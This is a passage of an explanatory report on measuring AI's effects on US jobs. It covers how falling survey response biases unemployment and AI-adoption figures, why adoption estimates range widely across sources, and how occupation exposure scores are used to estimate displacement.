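If the response rate and the difference between the two groups both stay the same, the bias is the same every month, so measured monthly changes are still correct. But a falling response rate creates a false trend. With the same one-point difference, a survey understates unemployment by 0.13 points at an 87% response rate and by 0.31 points at 69%. If the response rate fell from 87% to 69%, measured unemployment would drift down by 0.18 points even if actual unemployment had not changed. This is a particular problem for research on AI, because AI has spread through the economy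 while response rates were falling.

Displacement could also change how respondents differ from nonrespondents. The household survey samples addresses, and interviewers don't follow people who move. If workers who lost their jobs to AI were more likely to move or to avoid interviewers, the survey would miss some of the people who matter most for measuring AI's effect on jobs.

Surveys of AI adoption often have much lower response rates, which makes the multiplier larger. Suppose 12% of firms respond, a typical rate for the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey, and 20% of those firms use AI compared with 15% of the rest. The survey would then give an adoption rate of 20% when the true rate was 15.6%. These usage figures are invented, but firms interested in AI might well be more willing to answer questions about it.

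Agencies reduce bias by reweighting an unrepresentative sample so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. If too few young men answer, each one who does counts for more. This removes bias only if the young men who answer are like those who don't. If unemployed young men are less likely to respond than employed young men of the same age, race and state, the weights can't correct for it.

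### What studies of the household survey have found

To measure the bias directly, researchers need information about people who didn't answer. For a Census Bureau working paper, *Incorporating Administrative Data in Survey Weights*, Eggleston, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) linked tax, Social Security and other government records to both responding and nonresponding households, and used them to build new weights. Before March 2020 the new weights made little difference to the unemployment rate, but they raised the labor force participation rate, the share of the population that is working or looking for work, by 0.2 percentage points. During the worst of the pandemic disruption, the reweighted unemployment rate differed from the official one by about 0.2 points in some months. GAO puts the gap in 2020 at 0.2 to 0.4 points, comparable to the survey's margin of error at the time. A 2020 study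 by McIllece estimated the pandemic's effect at no more than 0.1 points.

In a 2024 article in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott instead used the fact that many households answer in some months and not in others. They inferred what a household was doing when it didn't respond from its answers in the surrounding months. They also found that nonresponse had little effect on the unemployment rate. But refusals had lowered measured participation, and accounted for 10% of its reported decline between 2000 and 2020. This matters for measuring displacement because the participation rate falls when workers who lose their jobs give up looking for another.

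Cai and Baker reached a much less reassuring conclusion in 2021, finding that unemployed people were considerably more likely than others to be missing from a later interview. After correcting for this and for people the survey doesn't cover, they estimated that unemployment was 0.7 percentage points higher than reported between 2003 and 2019, according to CEPR, the think tank where Baker works. For Black men aged 16 to 24, the difference was 3.6 points.

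The response rate was about 90% in 2013, so nonresponse alone could have caused an error of 0.7 points only if the unemployment rate was about seven points higher among nonrespondents than among respondents, which is a very large difference. People missing from the survey's coverage account for some of the 0.7 points, so the actual difference could have been smaller. GAO reviewed two studies with estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 points and judged their methods weaker than those of the Census Bureau study.

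The studies GAO reviewed stop at 2021. The Census Bureau planned to fill this gap with a study of 2020 to 2024, which it expected to release in May 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) said it would link to the study once it was finished, but on October 28, 2026, the list of bias studies on its *CPS Response Rates* page still ended with the January 2024 working paper. According to GAO, BLS has also commissioned a study of bias in the payroll survey and, as of July 2026, expected to publish it by the end of the year.

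More recent evidence from the household survey's annual supplement on income does show bias. The Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2024) reports that nonresponse has made income figures 2% to 3% too high since 2020, and official poverty rates 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points too low. The same method showed no significant bias in poverty rates for 2017 to 2019. If people with low incomes have become less likely to respond, unemployed people may have too, although nobody has yet shown this for the monthly survey.

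Brookings cites an estimate that nonresponse bias may not appear until the response rate falls below 30%. The income results give reason to doubt this, since the household survey's response rate was far above 30% throughout. The formula has no such threshold either. Bias also depends on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents, so a survey with a 70% response rate can be badly biased and one with a 20% response rate can be accurate.

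Answers can also be wrong. Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, compared 18 measures of income and government benefits in the annual supplement with administrative records covering more than two decades. They found that the largest source of bias was respondents failing to report money they had received, and concluded that getting more accurate answers would help more than getting more people to answer. People probably report whether they have a job more accurately than whether they received a particular benefit, so the finding may not apply to unemployment. It is more relevant to questions about AI use, which respondents may misunderstand.

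### The United Kingdom's Labour Force Survey

Response to the Labour Force Survey, the United Kingdom's equivalent of the household survey, had fallen below 20% when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the standard estimates in October 2023. At 20% response, a one-point difference between the unemployment rates of respondents and nonrespondents produces an error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.31 at 69% response.

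While the figures were suspended, the ONS took its last accepted survey estimates and updated them using growth rates from payroll tax records and counts of people claiming unemployment benefits. It brought back survey-based estimates in February 2024, with new population weights. Its estimate of the unemployment rate for September to November 2023 then changed from 4.2%, under the temporary method, to 3.9%. This 0.3-point difference is as large as the change the US survey is now designed to detect.

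Response rates are falling in many other countries as well. In *Eroding Participation in Labor Force Surveys*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fotopoulou, Kejji and colleagues (2026) collected response rates for 39 countries, most of them rich. Rates fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year over about a decade where participation was voluntary, as in the United States and the United Kingdom, but were broadly stable where it was mandatory. Fotopoulou and colleagues note that this is a correlation, though they think the legal requirement is the likely cause.

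The household survey's response rate fell faster than that average, by more than 2 percentage points a year between late 2020 and the 2025 shutdown. It was still about 66% in February 2026. At 2 points a year, it would take more than 20 years to fall to the British level, but the US rate has already dropped sharply twice, in the pandemic and after the shutdown.

### Large samples that are not random

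Because survey response is falling, researchers have turned to private data that cover far more people or firms than any survey. A payroll company may hold records for millions of workers, but those workers are not a random sample, because their employers chose to become customers.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows how much this matters:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

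Here f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies. The symbol ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the outcome, not the correlation between months used above. If firms that use AI are more likely than others to be in the data, ρ is positive and the data overstate adoption.

Suppose a data source covers 20% of all firms and the correlation is 0.05. The square root of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 is 2, so the error is 0.05 × 2 × σ, or a tenth of a standard deviation. A simple random sample of n firms has a typical error of σ ÷ √n, which is also a tenth of a standard deviation when n is 100. The United States has about 6 million firms with employees, so records on 1.2 million of them would be about as informative as a random sample of 100.

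In this example, a correlation of only 0.05 would arise if 24% of the firms in the data used AI and 19% of the others did. The data would then show an adoption rate of 24%, when the true rate was 20%.

Increasing coverage from 20% to 50% would make the data as informative as a random sample of 400. Halving the correlation would have the same effect without adding any firms. Random selection is effective because it makes the correlation tiny, typically around 0.0004 for a population of 6 million.

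Meng's identity is the formula for nonresponse bias rewritten with f in place of the response rate. This is why a BLS survey of 60,000 households can be more accurate than a payroll company's records on millions of people. BLS chooses the households at random, so only the third or so that don't respond can bias the result. With the company's records, everyone it doesn't serve can bias the result.

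Researchers can calculate the correlation only if they know the true answer, which they usually don't. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues used the CDC's figures to check three surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's online Household Pulse Survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overstated it by 14 points. A survey by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a week, but it recruited its panel more carefully and came much closer. Bradley and colleagues calculated that 250,000 responses could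 be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

Both large surveys had already been reweighted. *Nonresponse and Coverage Bias in the Household Pulse Survey* (Eggleston and Lieberman, 2024) later compared that survey's respondents with administrative records. The survey had a single-digit response rate and was less representative than the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's much larger survey that people are legally required to answer. Reweighting made it much more representative, though more for some characteristics than others. Even after reweighting, it had missed the vaccination rate by 14 points, perhaps because people who are willing to answer a government survey are also more willing to be vaccinated than others of the same age and education. Data on AI use could have the same problem if the people and firms most interested in new technology are also the most likely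 to be in the data.

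## Measuring how many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of the share of US businesses that used AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78% in a chart by Goldschlag. The 9% is the year's average from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which about 20,000 firms answer each round. The 78% comes from a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which 1,032 senior executives answered. With this many responses, the sampling error in either figure should be a few percentage points at most.

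The 78% estimates the share of workers whose employers use AI, not the share of businesses that use it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board. In the same survey, 69% of firms used AI. Most of the remaining spread also comes from measurement choices, such as what to count as AI, whom to ask and how often someone has to use it to count as a user.

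### The sources and their latest figures

Researchers can survey firms, survey workers or look at what firms buy. The table gives a recent figure from each main source. The BTOS figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of Census data. The figure from Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, comes from Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The Gallup figure comes from Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, and the worker survey figure comes from Poleg, who keeps a public dashboard of economic data. The supplement is a set of extra AI questions that the Census Bureau added to the BTOS from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026. Its results appear in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues.

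| Source | Who supplies the answer | Size and response | What counts as use | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Someone at the firm | 1.2 million firms in six panels, 10 to 15% response | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% of firms, September 21 to October 4, 2026 |
| BTOS supplement | Someone at the firm | About 117,000 replies, 10% response | AI in a business function | 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, winter 2025–26 |
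| Annual Business Survey | Someone at the firm | 300,000 to 850,000 firms | Testing or using AI | About 6% of firms, 2020 to 2022 |
| Ramp AI Index | No one; Ramp sees the payments | More than 85,000 customers | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% of customers, September 2026 |
| Executive survey | Senior executives | 1,032 US replies | Any of seven AI-related technologies | 69% of firms, 78% weighted by employment, November 2025 |
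| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18 to 64 | About 5,000 people a quarter, from an online panel | Generative AI for work in the past week | Nearly 40% of workers, second quarter of 2026 |
| Gallup | Employees | 23,717 replies | AI at work, by frequency | 50% of employees, February 2026 |

The Annual Business Survey's figure is mainly of historical interest, because nearly all of the period it covers came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found that fewer than 6% of firms in the survey's 2018 round used any of five AI-related technologies, though most very large firms used at least one.

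The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which offers a rough check on its answers. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms said they did in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026. The 24.6% measured in the fall was slightly above that range.

### What counts as AI

The executives could choose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning for data processing, and text generation by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Weighted by employment, 78% of firms used at least one technology on the list and 54% used language models, so the survey's estimate of AI use varies by 24 percentage points depending on which definition is used.

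The wording of a survey question affects how many people report using AI, even when researchers mean the same technology. The Annual Business Survey has described AI as "a branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent". The BTOS question gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, and an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot might not think any of them applied to her. The Real-Time Population Survey covers only generative AI, but it names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. Executives shown a list of seven technologies probably also remember uses they would leave out when answering one general question.

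### Firms or workers

At the end of 2025, the BTOS found that 18% of firms used AI, while 41% of workers told the Real-Time Population Survey that they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures can be right because firms with 250 or more employees are the most likely to use AI, and Allen shows that they account for 56% of employment but only 0.9% of US firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates that an average of 40.7% of firms that size used AI in the fall of 2026, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees.

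Weighting by employment counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 1,000, and only the large firm uses AI. The adoption rate is 1% unweighted and about 50% weighted by employment. Neither rate is the share of workers who use AI, since many people at the large firm may not use it.

Allen wrote in April 2026 that weighting and the makeup of the two samples probably explained a considerable share of the gap between the BTOS and the executive survey. A month later, the Census Bureau published its own employment-weighted rate. Weighting raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%, closing 14 points of the 60-point gap. The other 46 points must come from differences in what the two surveys counted, who answered and who chose to take part.

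Surveys that don't try to represent all firms can give even higher figures. Benaich reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

### Use in production or any use

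Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. From November 17, it asked whether they had used it "in any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10% in September to 17.3% in the first round with the new wording.

The old question left out much of what firms do with AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* pointed out that software companies might not know how to answer the question, and that it ignored finance, sales and customer service. The supplement supports this criticism. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 45% in strategy and business development. Production was among the least common uses.

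Joining the old and new series into one that runs from 2023 to 2026 requires estimating what the new question would have shown in earlier years. The rate would have risen a little between September and November even without the new wording. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits a trend of 4.4 percentage points a year to the last year or so of the old series, or about 0.7 points in two months. On that trend, the November figure would have been about 10.7% with the old wording, so the new wording added about 6.6 points, or multiplied the rate by 1.62.

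An analyst can apply that correction to the earlier figures in two ways:

spliced rate = old rate + 6.6 points

spliced rate = old rate × 1.62

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the old question put AI adoption at 3.7% in September 2023. Correcting for the change in the question raises that figure to 10.3% if the correction is added, or 6.0% if it is multiplied. By the fall of 2026, adoption had grown 2.4-fold under the first correction and 4.1-fold under the second. Without any correction, it would seem to have grown 6.6-fold.

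There is some evidence for both multiplying and adding. Multiplying assumes that the wording raised every industry's rate by the same percentage, but Allen found increases ranging from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. In percentage points the two increases were much closer, at 10.6 and 7.5, which favors adding. But adding assumes that as many firms used AI only outside production in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, as in 2025, which is unlikely. The two results are best treated as a range, with a separate correction for each industry.

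The choice also affects whether adoption seems to have sped up. Under the new wording, the rate rose 7.3 points in 46 weeks, or about 8.3 points a year, nearly double the old trend of 4.4. Multiplying the old trend by 1.62 raises it to 7.1 points a year, which removes most of the apparent acceleration.

The surest way to splice the old and new series is to ask one random half of the panel the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds, then measure the difference. The supplement is a partial substitute because it had separate questions about producing goods, providing services and other functions. Researchers could use those answers to approximate the old definition, although they cover six months instead of two weeks.

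The 24.6% is the last reading before the survey changed again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). Since October 19, BTOS respondents have seen a question about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The question's examples also changed and now include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding.

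The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose to 13.9%, but no one had established a link to the new name, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The unfamiliar term might lower the measured rate, while the more concrete examples might raise it. The Census Bureau changed both at once, so the series alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

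### The time window

In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 workers in the fall of 2025, 12% said they used AI at work every day, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year, Fortune (2026) reported. By February 2026, the shares were 13%, 28% and 50%. Any of these figures could be reported as the share of workers who use AI.

Comparisons between polls are misleading when the polls count different frequencies of use. Goldschlag lists Gallup's 2025 figure as 19%, next to 21% from the Pew Research Center, as if both measured the same thing. The 19% is probably the share who used AI a few times a week or more, because Gallup's share for use at least a few times a year was already 21% in 2023.

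Excluding the most casual users lowers estimates of AI use much less than counting only daily users does. In the November 2025 Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, 35.2% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had done so every day that week.

### Who answers

The person who fills in a firm's BTOS questionnaire may not know whether colleagues use AI. At the end of 2025, when 18% of firms said they used AI, another 10 to 11% answered "do not know". If all of those firms used AI, the rate would have been about 29%.

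Some respondents may answer "no" because they don't know their firm uses AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI without formal adoption. Other firms had adopted AI, but no worker used it for tasks, as can happen with automated systems.

The worker survey suggests that firms' respondents miss more than this. In the supplement, firms that reported any use by workers employed 41% of the workforce. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI themselves. These figures would agree only if every worker in those firms used it, which is implausible. The populations differ somewhat, because the BTOS omits government agencies and self-employed people. Even so, either many firms don't know about their workers' AI use or the worker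 survey overstates it.

The worker survey might well overstate AI use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain that the survey company Qualtrics recruits participants from an online panel of about 15 million people, who volunteer for a small payment. The researchers set targets for age, education, income and other traits, then reweight the answers to match the household survey. The results match government surveys on earnings, hours and remote work, which were not targets. Their estimate of ChatGPT use was also close to that of a survey that drew addresses at random and included people without internet access. This is good evidence that the survey is accurate, but workers who take online surveys for money may still use AI more than others of the same age and education.

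Executives have a wider view of their firms than the average employee, but they may feel pressure to report that they are using AI to become more efficient. Early on, when companies were worried about security, executives may have felt pressure not to report AI use. Allen mentions both possibilities and says more research is needed.

### Payments to AI companies

Ramp measures AI adoption by what its customers buy, so its index doesn't depend on what survey respondents know. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product or service. The index rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026 and 55.9% in September.

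The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) described the index's September figure as more than half of "all businesses", but the index covers only Ramp's customers. The index leaves out free accounts, which should make its rate lower than the BTOS rate, yet its rate is more than twice as high. Ramp's customers have already moved their expenses to a financial technology company's software, so they are probably quicker than most businesses to buy AI.

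Meng's identity can be used to estimate how strong this selection would have to be. Ramp's 85,000 customers are about 1.4% of the 6 million US firms with employees. If the BTOS figure of 24.6% is right, a correlation of 0.09 between being a Ramp customer and using AI is enough to explain the whole difference. As an estimate of the national rate, the index would then be about as accurate as a random sample of two firms. The BTOS has a low response rate and its figure may be too low, but it would have to be far too low for the two estimates to agree.

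The index is more useful for tracking changes among the customers it covers. For example, it shows that Anthropic overtook OpenAI during 2026 as the AI provider with the most paying customers in that group, which a survey with a yes-or-no question can't capture.

### Embedded AI and intensity of use

Ramp's data don't capture AI features in software that a firm buys for another purpose, and they don't show whether employees use the AI subscriptions their firm pays for. Surveys also miss some embedded AI because respondents may not know about it. As software companies add AI to email and office programs, the true share of firms with some AI in use may approach 100%, which would make a yes-or-no measure uninformative.

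How much firms use AI will then matter more than whether they use it, and use is still low. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, including the US sample in the table. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. In the BTOS supplement, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

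Bick and colleagues call adoption among workers "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which ones they did with AI's help. Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six had rates above 70%, and no individual task had a rate that high. Workers doing nearly the same job therefore often differ in whether they use AI. Usage logs can't show this because they exclude people who don't use the product.

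### Which figure answers which question

The unit in the figure should match the unit in the question, and comparisons over time should stay within one source and one wording.

- For the share of US businesses that use AI, use the BTOS: 24.6% in early fall 2026, for any business function in the past two weeks.
- For the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs, use the Real-Time Population Survey: nearly 40% in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's share for weekly use is a useful check, though it covers all AI.
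- For how many workers have an employer that uses AI, which matters most for research on jobs, use an employment-weighted rate. The BTOS supplement's 32% is probably too low, since some respondents don't know. Allen treats the executives' 78% as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work.
- For how much people use AI, use daily use or hours. Gallup's figure for daily use was 13% of employees in February 2026.
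- For which AI companies businesses are paying, use Ramp, and describe the result as a share of Ramp's customers.
- For adoption before ChatGPT, use the Annual Business Survey.

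## Estimating job displacement from occupation data in public surveys

Because no federal source has both a question about AI and data on workers' occupations, economists estimate displacement with exposure scores. They check whether jobs, hiring or pay have fallen in high-scoring occupations relative to other occupations since ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

### The standard procedure

Most studies follow the same steps:

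1. Score the occupations. Most scores start from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists about 19,000 tasks for nearly 900 occupations.
2. Attach the scores to data on jobs. The household survey has an occupation code for each worker, so researchers can give her the score of her occupation. With OEWS, they attach the scores to the yearly totals for each occupation. The databases use different codes, so researchers also need a conversion table.
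3. Choose an outcome, such as employment, unemployment or pay, and a date that separates the years before generative AI from the years after.
4. Calculate how the outcome changed in the more exposed occupations, and subtract the change in the less exposed ones.

If employment fell by 3% in exposed occupations and grew by 2% in the others, the estimated effect is −3 − 2, or −5 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring.

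With hundreds of occupations and several years of data, researchers estimate the same thing with a regression:

log(employment) = occupation effect + year effect + β × exposure × after + error

The variable "after" is 0 in the years before the dividing date and 1 from then on. The occupation effect accounts for permanent differences between occupations, such as there being far more cashiers than actuaries, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all occupations that year. β measures the extra change in exposed occupations after these adjustments. If exposure is a yes-or-no variable, β is roughly the percentage gap between the two groups. If it is a score from 0 to 1, β is the gap between an occupation that scores 1 and one that scores 0, which can be much wider than the gap between any two real occupations.

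### What must hold for β to show an effect of AI

Comparing exposed occupations with the others assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without generative AI. This is a strong assumption because the two groups employ very different people. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, updated November 2026) ranked US occupations by how much their exposure had risen. In the bottom quarter, 11% of workers had a bachelor's degree and average pay was about $21 an hour, compared with 63% and $46 in the top quarter.

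Anything that affected educated office workers differently after 2022 therefore ends up in β, including the sharp rise in interest rates, the shrinking of technology companies after a hiring boom, and the move to remote work. In the spring of 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 percentage points in the quarter of occupations least exposed to AI and by about 5 in the most exposed quarter, so a study that starts in 2020 or 2021 would partly measure how the two groups recovered from the pandemic.

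Researchers can test the assumption by running the same comparison on years before ChatGPT. If this placebo test shows an "effect" of AI in 2019, something else is separating the groups. Passing the test supports the assumption but can't rule out another cause that first appeared after 2022.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each have 1 million workers, and 30,000 people lose exposed jobs and find unexposed ones. Employment falls by 3% in one group and rises by 3% in the other, so the estimated effect is −6%, although total employment hasn't changed.

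Finally, the agency must measure each occupation the same way before and after the dividing date. Otherwise, a change in method that affects exposed occupations more than others will look like an effect of AI.

### Kinds of exposure score

Some scores start from the abilities a job requires. In 2021 Felten, Raj and Seamans linked ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Others start from a job's tasks. For a 2024 paper, Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes.

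Dominski and colleagues built one of the most detailed task scores by splitting the O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and having models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate each one. The models estimated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person would still do it better. They repeated the ratings for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. The average occupation scored about 12 out of 100 at the first stage and 45 at the last. The three models ranked occupations almost identically but disagreed about the level of exposure, especially how much agents had added.

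A third kind of score uses AI companies' usage logs. Anthropic's score is the share of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, that it has observed people doing with its Claude models. Microsoft researchers made a similar score from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) calculated the correlations between the scores to see how closely they agree. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall together perfectly.

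| Score | Built from | Correlation with Eloundou score | Correlation with Anthropic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Judgments of tasks | – | 0.65 |
| Microsoft | Copilot conversations | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | 0.65 | – |

The two scores based on judgment agree fairly well. The two based on use agree much less, partly because Copilot and Claude have different customers. Either one explains only about 30% of the variation in the other.

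Which workers count as exposed depends on the measure. Proofreaders score 0.18 out of 1 on Anthropic's measure, but they have the second-largest rise in exposure on Dominski and colleagues' measure. Anthropic's score is 0.75 for computer programmers and 0.29 for software developers, who do similar work. A study that treated occupations scoring above 0.5 on Anthropic's measure as exposed would put 1.8 million software developers in the comparison group.

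Dominski and colleagues also checked several scores against workers' answers in the Real-Time Population Survey. Across 141 occupations, the correlation with reported use was 0.73 for the Eloundou score, 0.70 for a later Felten score, and 0.71 for the rise in their own score. Each score explains about half of the variation in use. Random errors in a score usually pull the estimated effect toward zero, because some affected occupations are counted as unaffected.

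Measures of observed use show what people do with AI, not just what they could do. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons, which may include a shortage of workers or pressure to cut costs, also affect employment directly. This makes it harder to separate AI's effect on jobs from the effects of those reasons. A score based on what the technology can do is less open to this problem.

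### The categories published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* as a supplement to its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. The categories combine several measures. BLS staff had previously relied on published scores. According to a BLS presentation, they first used the Felten scores to find occupations that AI might affect, then updated those scores with the ones from Eloundou and colleagues.

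The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' new categories group occupations by how exposed they are to AI relative to each other, according to the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*. The department, which runs California's unemployment insurance, plans to combine measures like these with the state's employment data.

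According to TechInformed, BLS warns that the categories don't distinguish work that AI would take over from work it would help people do, and that they are not forecasts of employment, wages or adoption. Some of the most exposed jobs are in computer and mathematical occupations, where BLS expects employment to grow by 7% over the decade, compared with nearly 4% for all occupations.

An official set of categories makes it harder for a researcher to try several scores and report the one with the most striking result. However, relative categories can't show that every occupation has become more exposed to AI, so a study that uses them should not treat being in the top group as a fixed level of exposure.

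### The change in the occupational mix

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, asked whether the mix of occupations has changed unusually fast since ChatGPT came out. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in some occupations should be shrinking quickly while the share in others grows.

A standard index of change in the occupational mix is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of workers to 45%, 33% and 22%, the changes add up to 10 points, so the index is 5%. This means at least 5% of workers would have to be in a different occupation to turn the old mix into the new one.

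The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the occupational mix changed somewhat faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the past, but the difference was not large and had begun before AI came into wide use. Scores for exposure, automation and augmentation (AI helping people do their work) showed no relation to changes in employment or unemployment. The lab's latest update, on October 14, 2026, again found no such relation and no clear link between AI's arrival and shifts in the occupational mix, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

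This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval across the whole labor market, but the index responds very little to smaller losses. Customer service representatives are about 1.7% of US workers. If AI eliminated a tenth of their jobs and the displaced workers all found work in other occupations, the index would rise by only 0.17 points. It also misses any change that leaves an occupation's size the same, such as older workers replacing younger ones.

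Sampling error raises the index even when the occupational mix hasn't changed, because the index adds absolute changes and random errors in the occupations' shares therefore don't cancel out. The household survey now reaches about 47,000 workers a month. If they were spread evenly over 450 occupations, comparing two independent months would give an index of about 5.5% from chance alone. If the survey still reached as large a share of the population as it did twenty years ago, the figure would be about 4.3%. A careful index has much less of this noise, because real occupations vary in size and averaging many months shrinks the error. Still, a shrinking sample makes the occupational mix appear to change faster. This error could not have produced Yale's finding of stability, though it might explain some of the recent acceleration.

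### Why studies of the household survey disagree

In 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag reached a conclusion similar to Yale's. They combined the household survey with AI exposure scores and found little evidence that employment outcomes differed by exposure, according to Goldschlag's summary. The first version of Dominski's study, also from 2025, used the same survey but found that more exposed occupations had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

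The November 2026 version uses data through June 2026 and scores from newer models, and its results differ again. Dominski and colleagues compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023, controlling for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workforce. They report results per standard deviation of the rise in exposure, which is about 12 points on their 100-point scale, or roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation. For all workers, a rise of that size was associated with 1.9% lower employment and 0.16 points higher unemployment, but neither result was statistically significant. For workers under 30, it was associated with about 8% lower employment, and placebo tests on 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern.

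These two results are consistent. People under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs in these occupations, so an 8% fall among them would lower total employment by about 2%, almost exactly the estimate for all workers. The standard error of that estimate is 1.45 points, so a true decline of 2% would usually not be statistically significant. A study that pools all ages can therefore find no significant effect in the same data where a study of young workers finds a decline.

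The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in exposed occupations, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers and did not lay off more existing workers. The household survey's unemployment rate is a poor measure of reduced hiring because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never worked has no occupation and no exposure score. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as an employed café worker.

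Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided part of this problem by studying recent graduates whatever their occupation. They used the household survey for June, July and August 2026, since graduates look for work in the summer and AI use had become widespread by then. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who say they want a job but don't meet the official definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

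One reason may be that Fairlie and Wu looked for the effect in the wrong group. Dominski and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from young people without a college degree, and mostly from office support and customer service jobs, with little contribution from programming and other technical occupations. If AI has hurt young people without degrees, they make a poor comparison group for graduates, although this would bias an unemployment comparison only if their unemployment had risen. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, also reports that workers without a bachelor's degree account for most of the gap in job growth between men and women.

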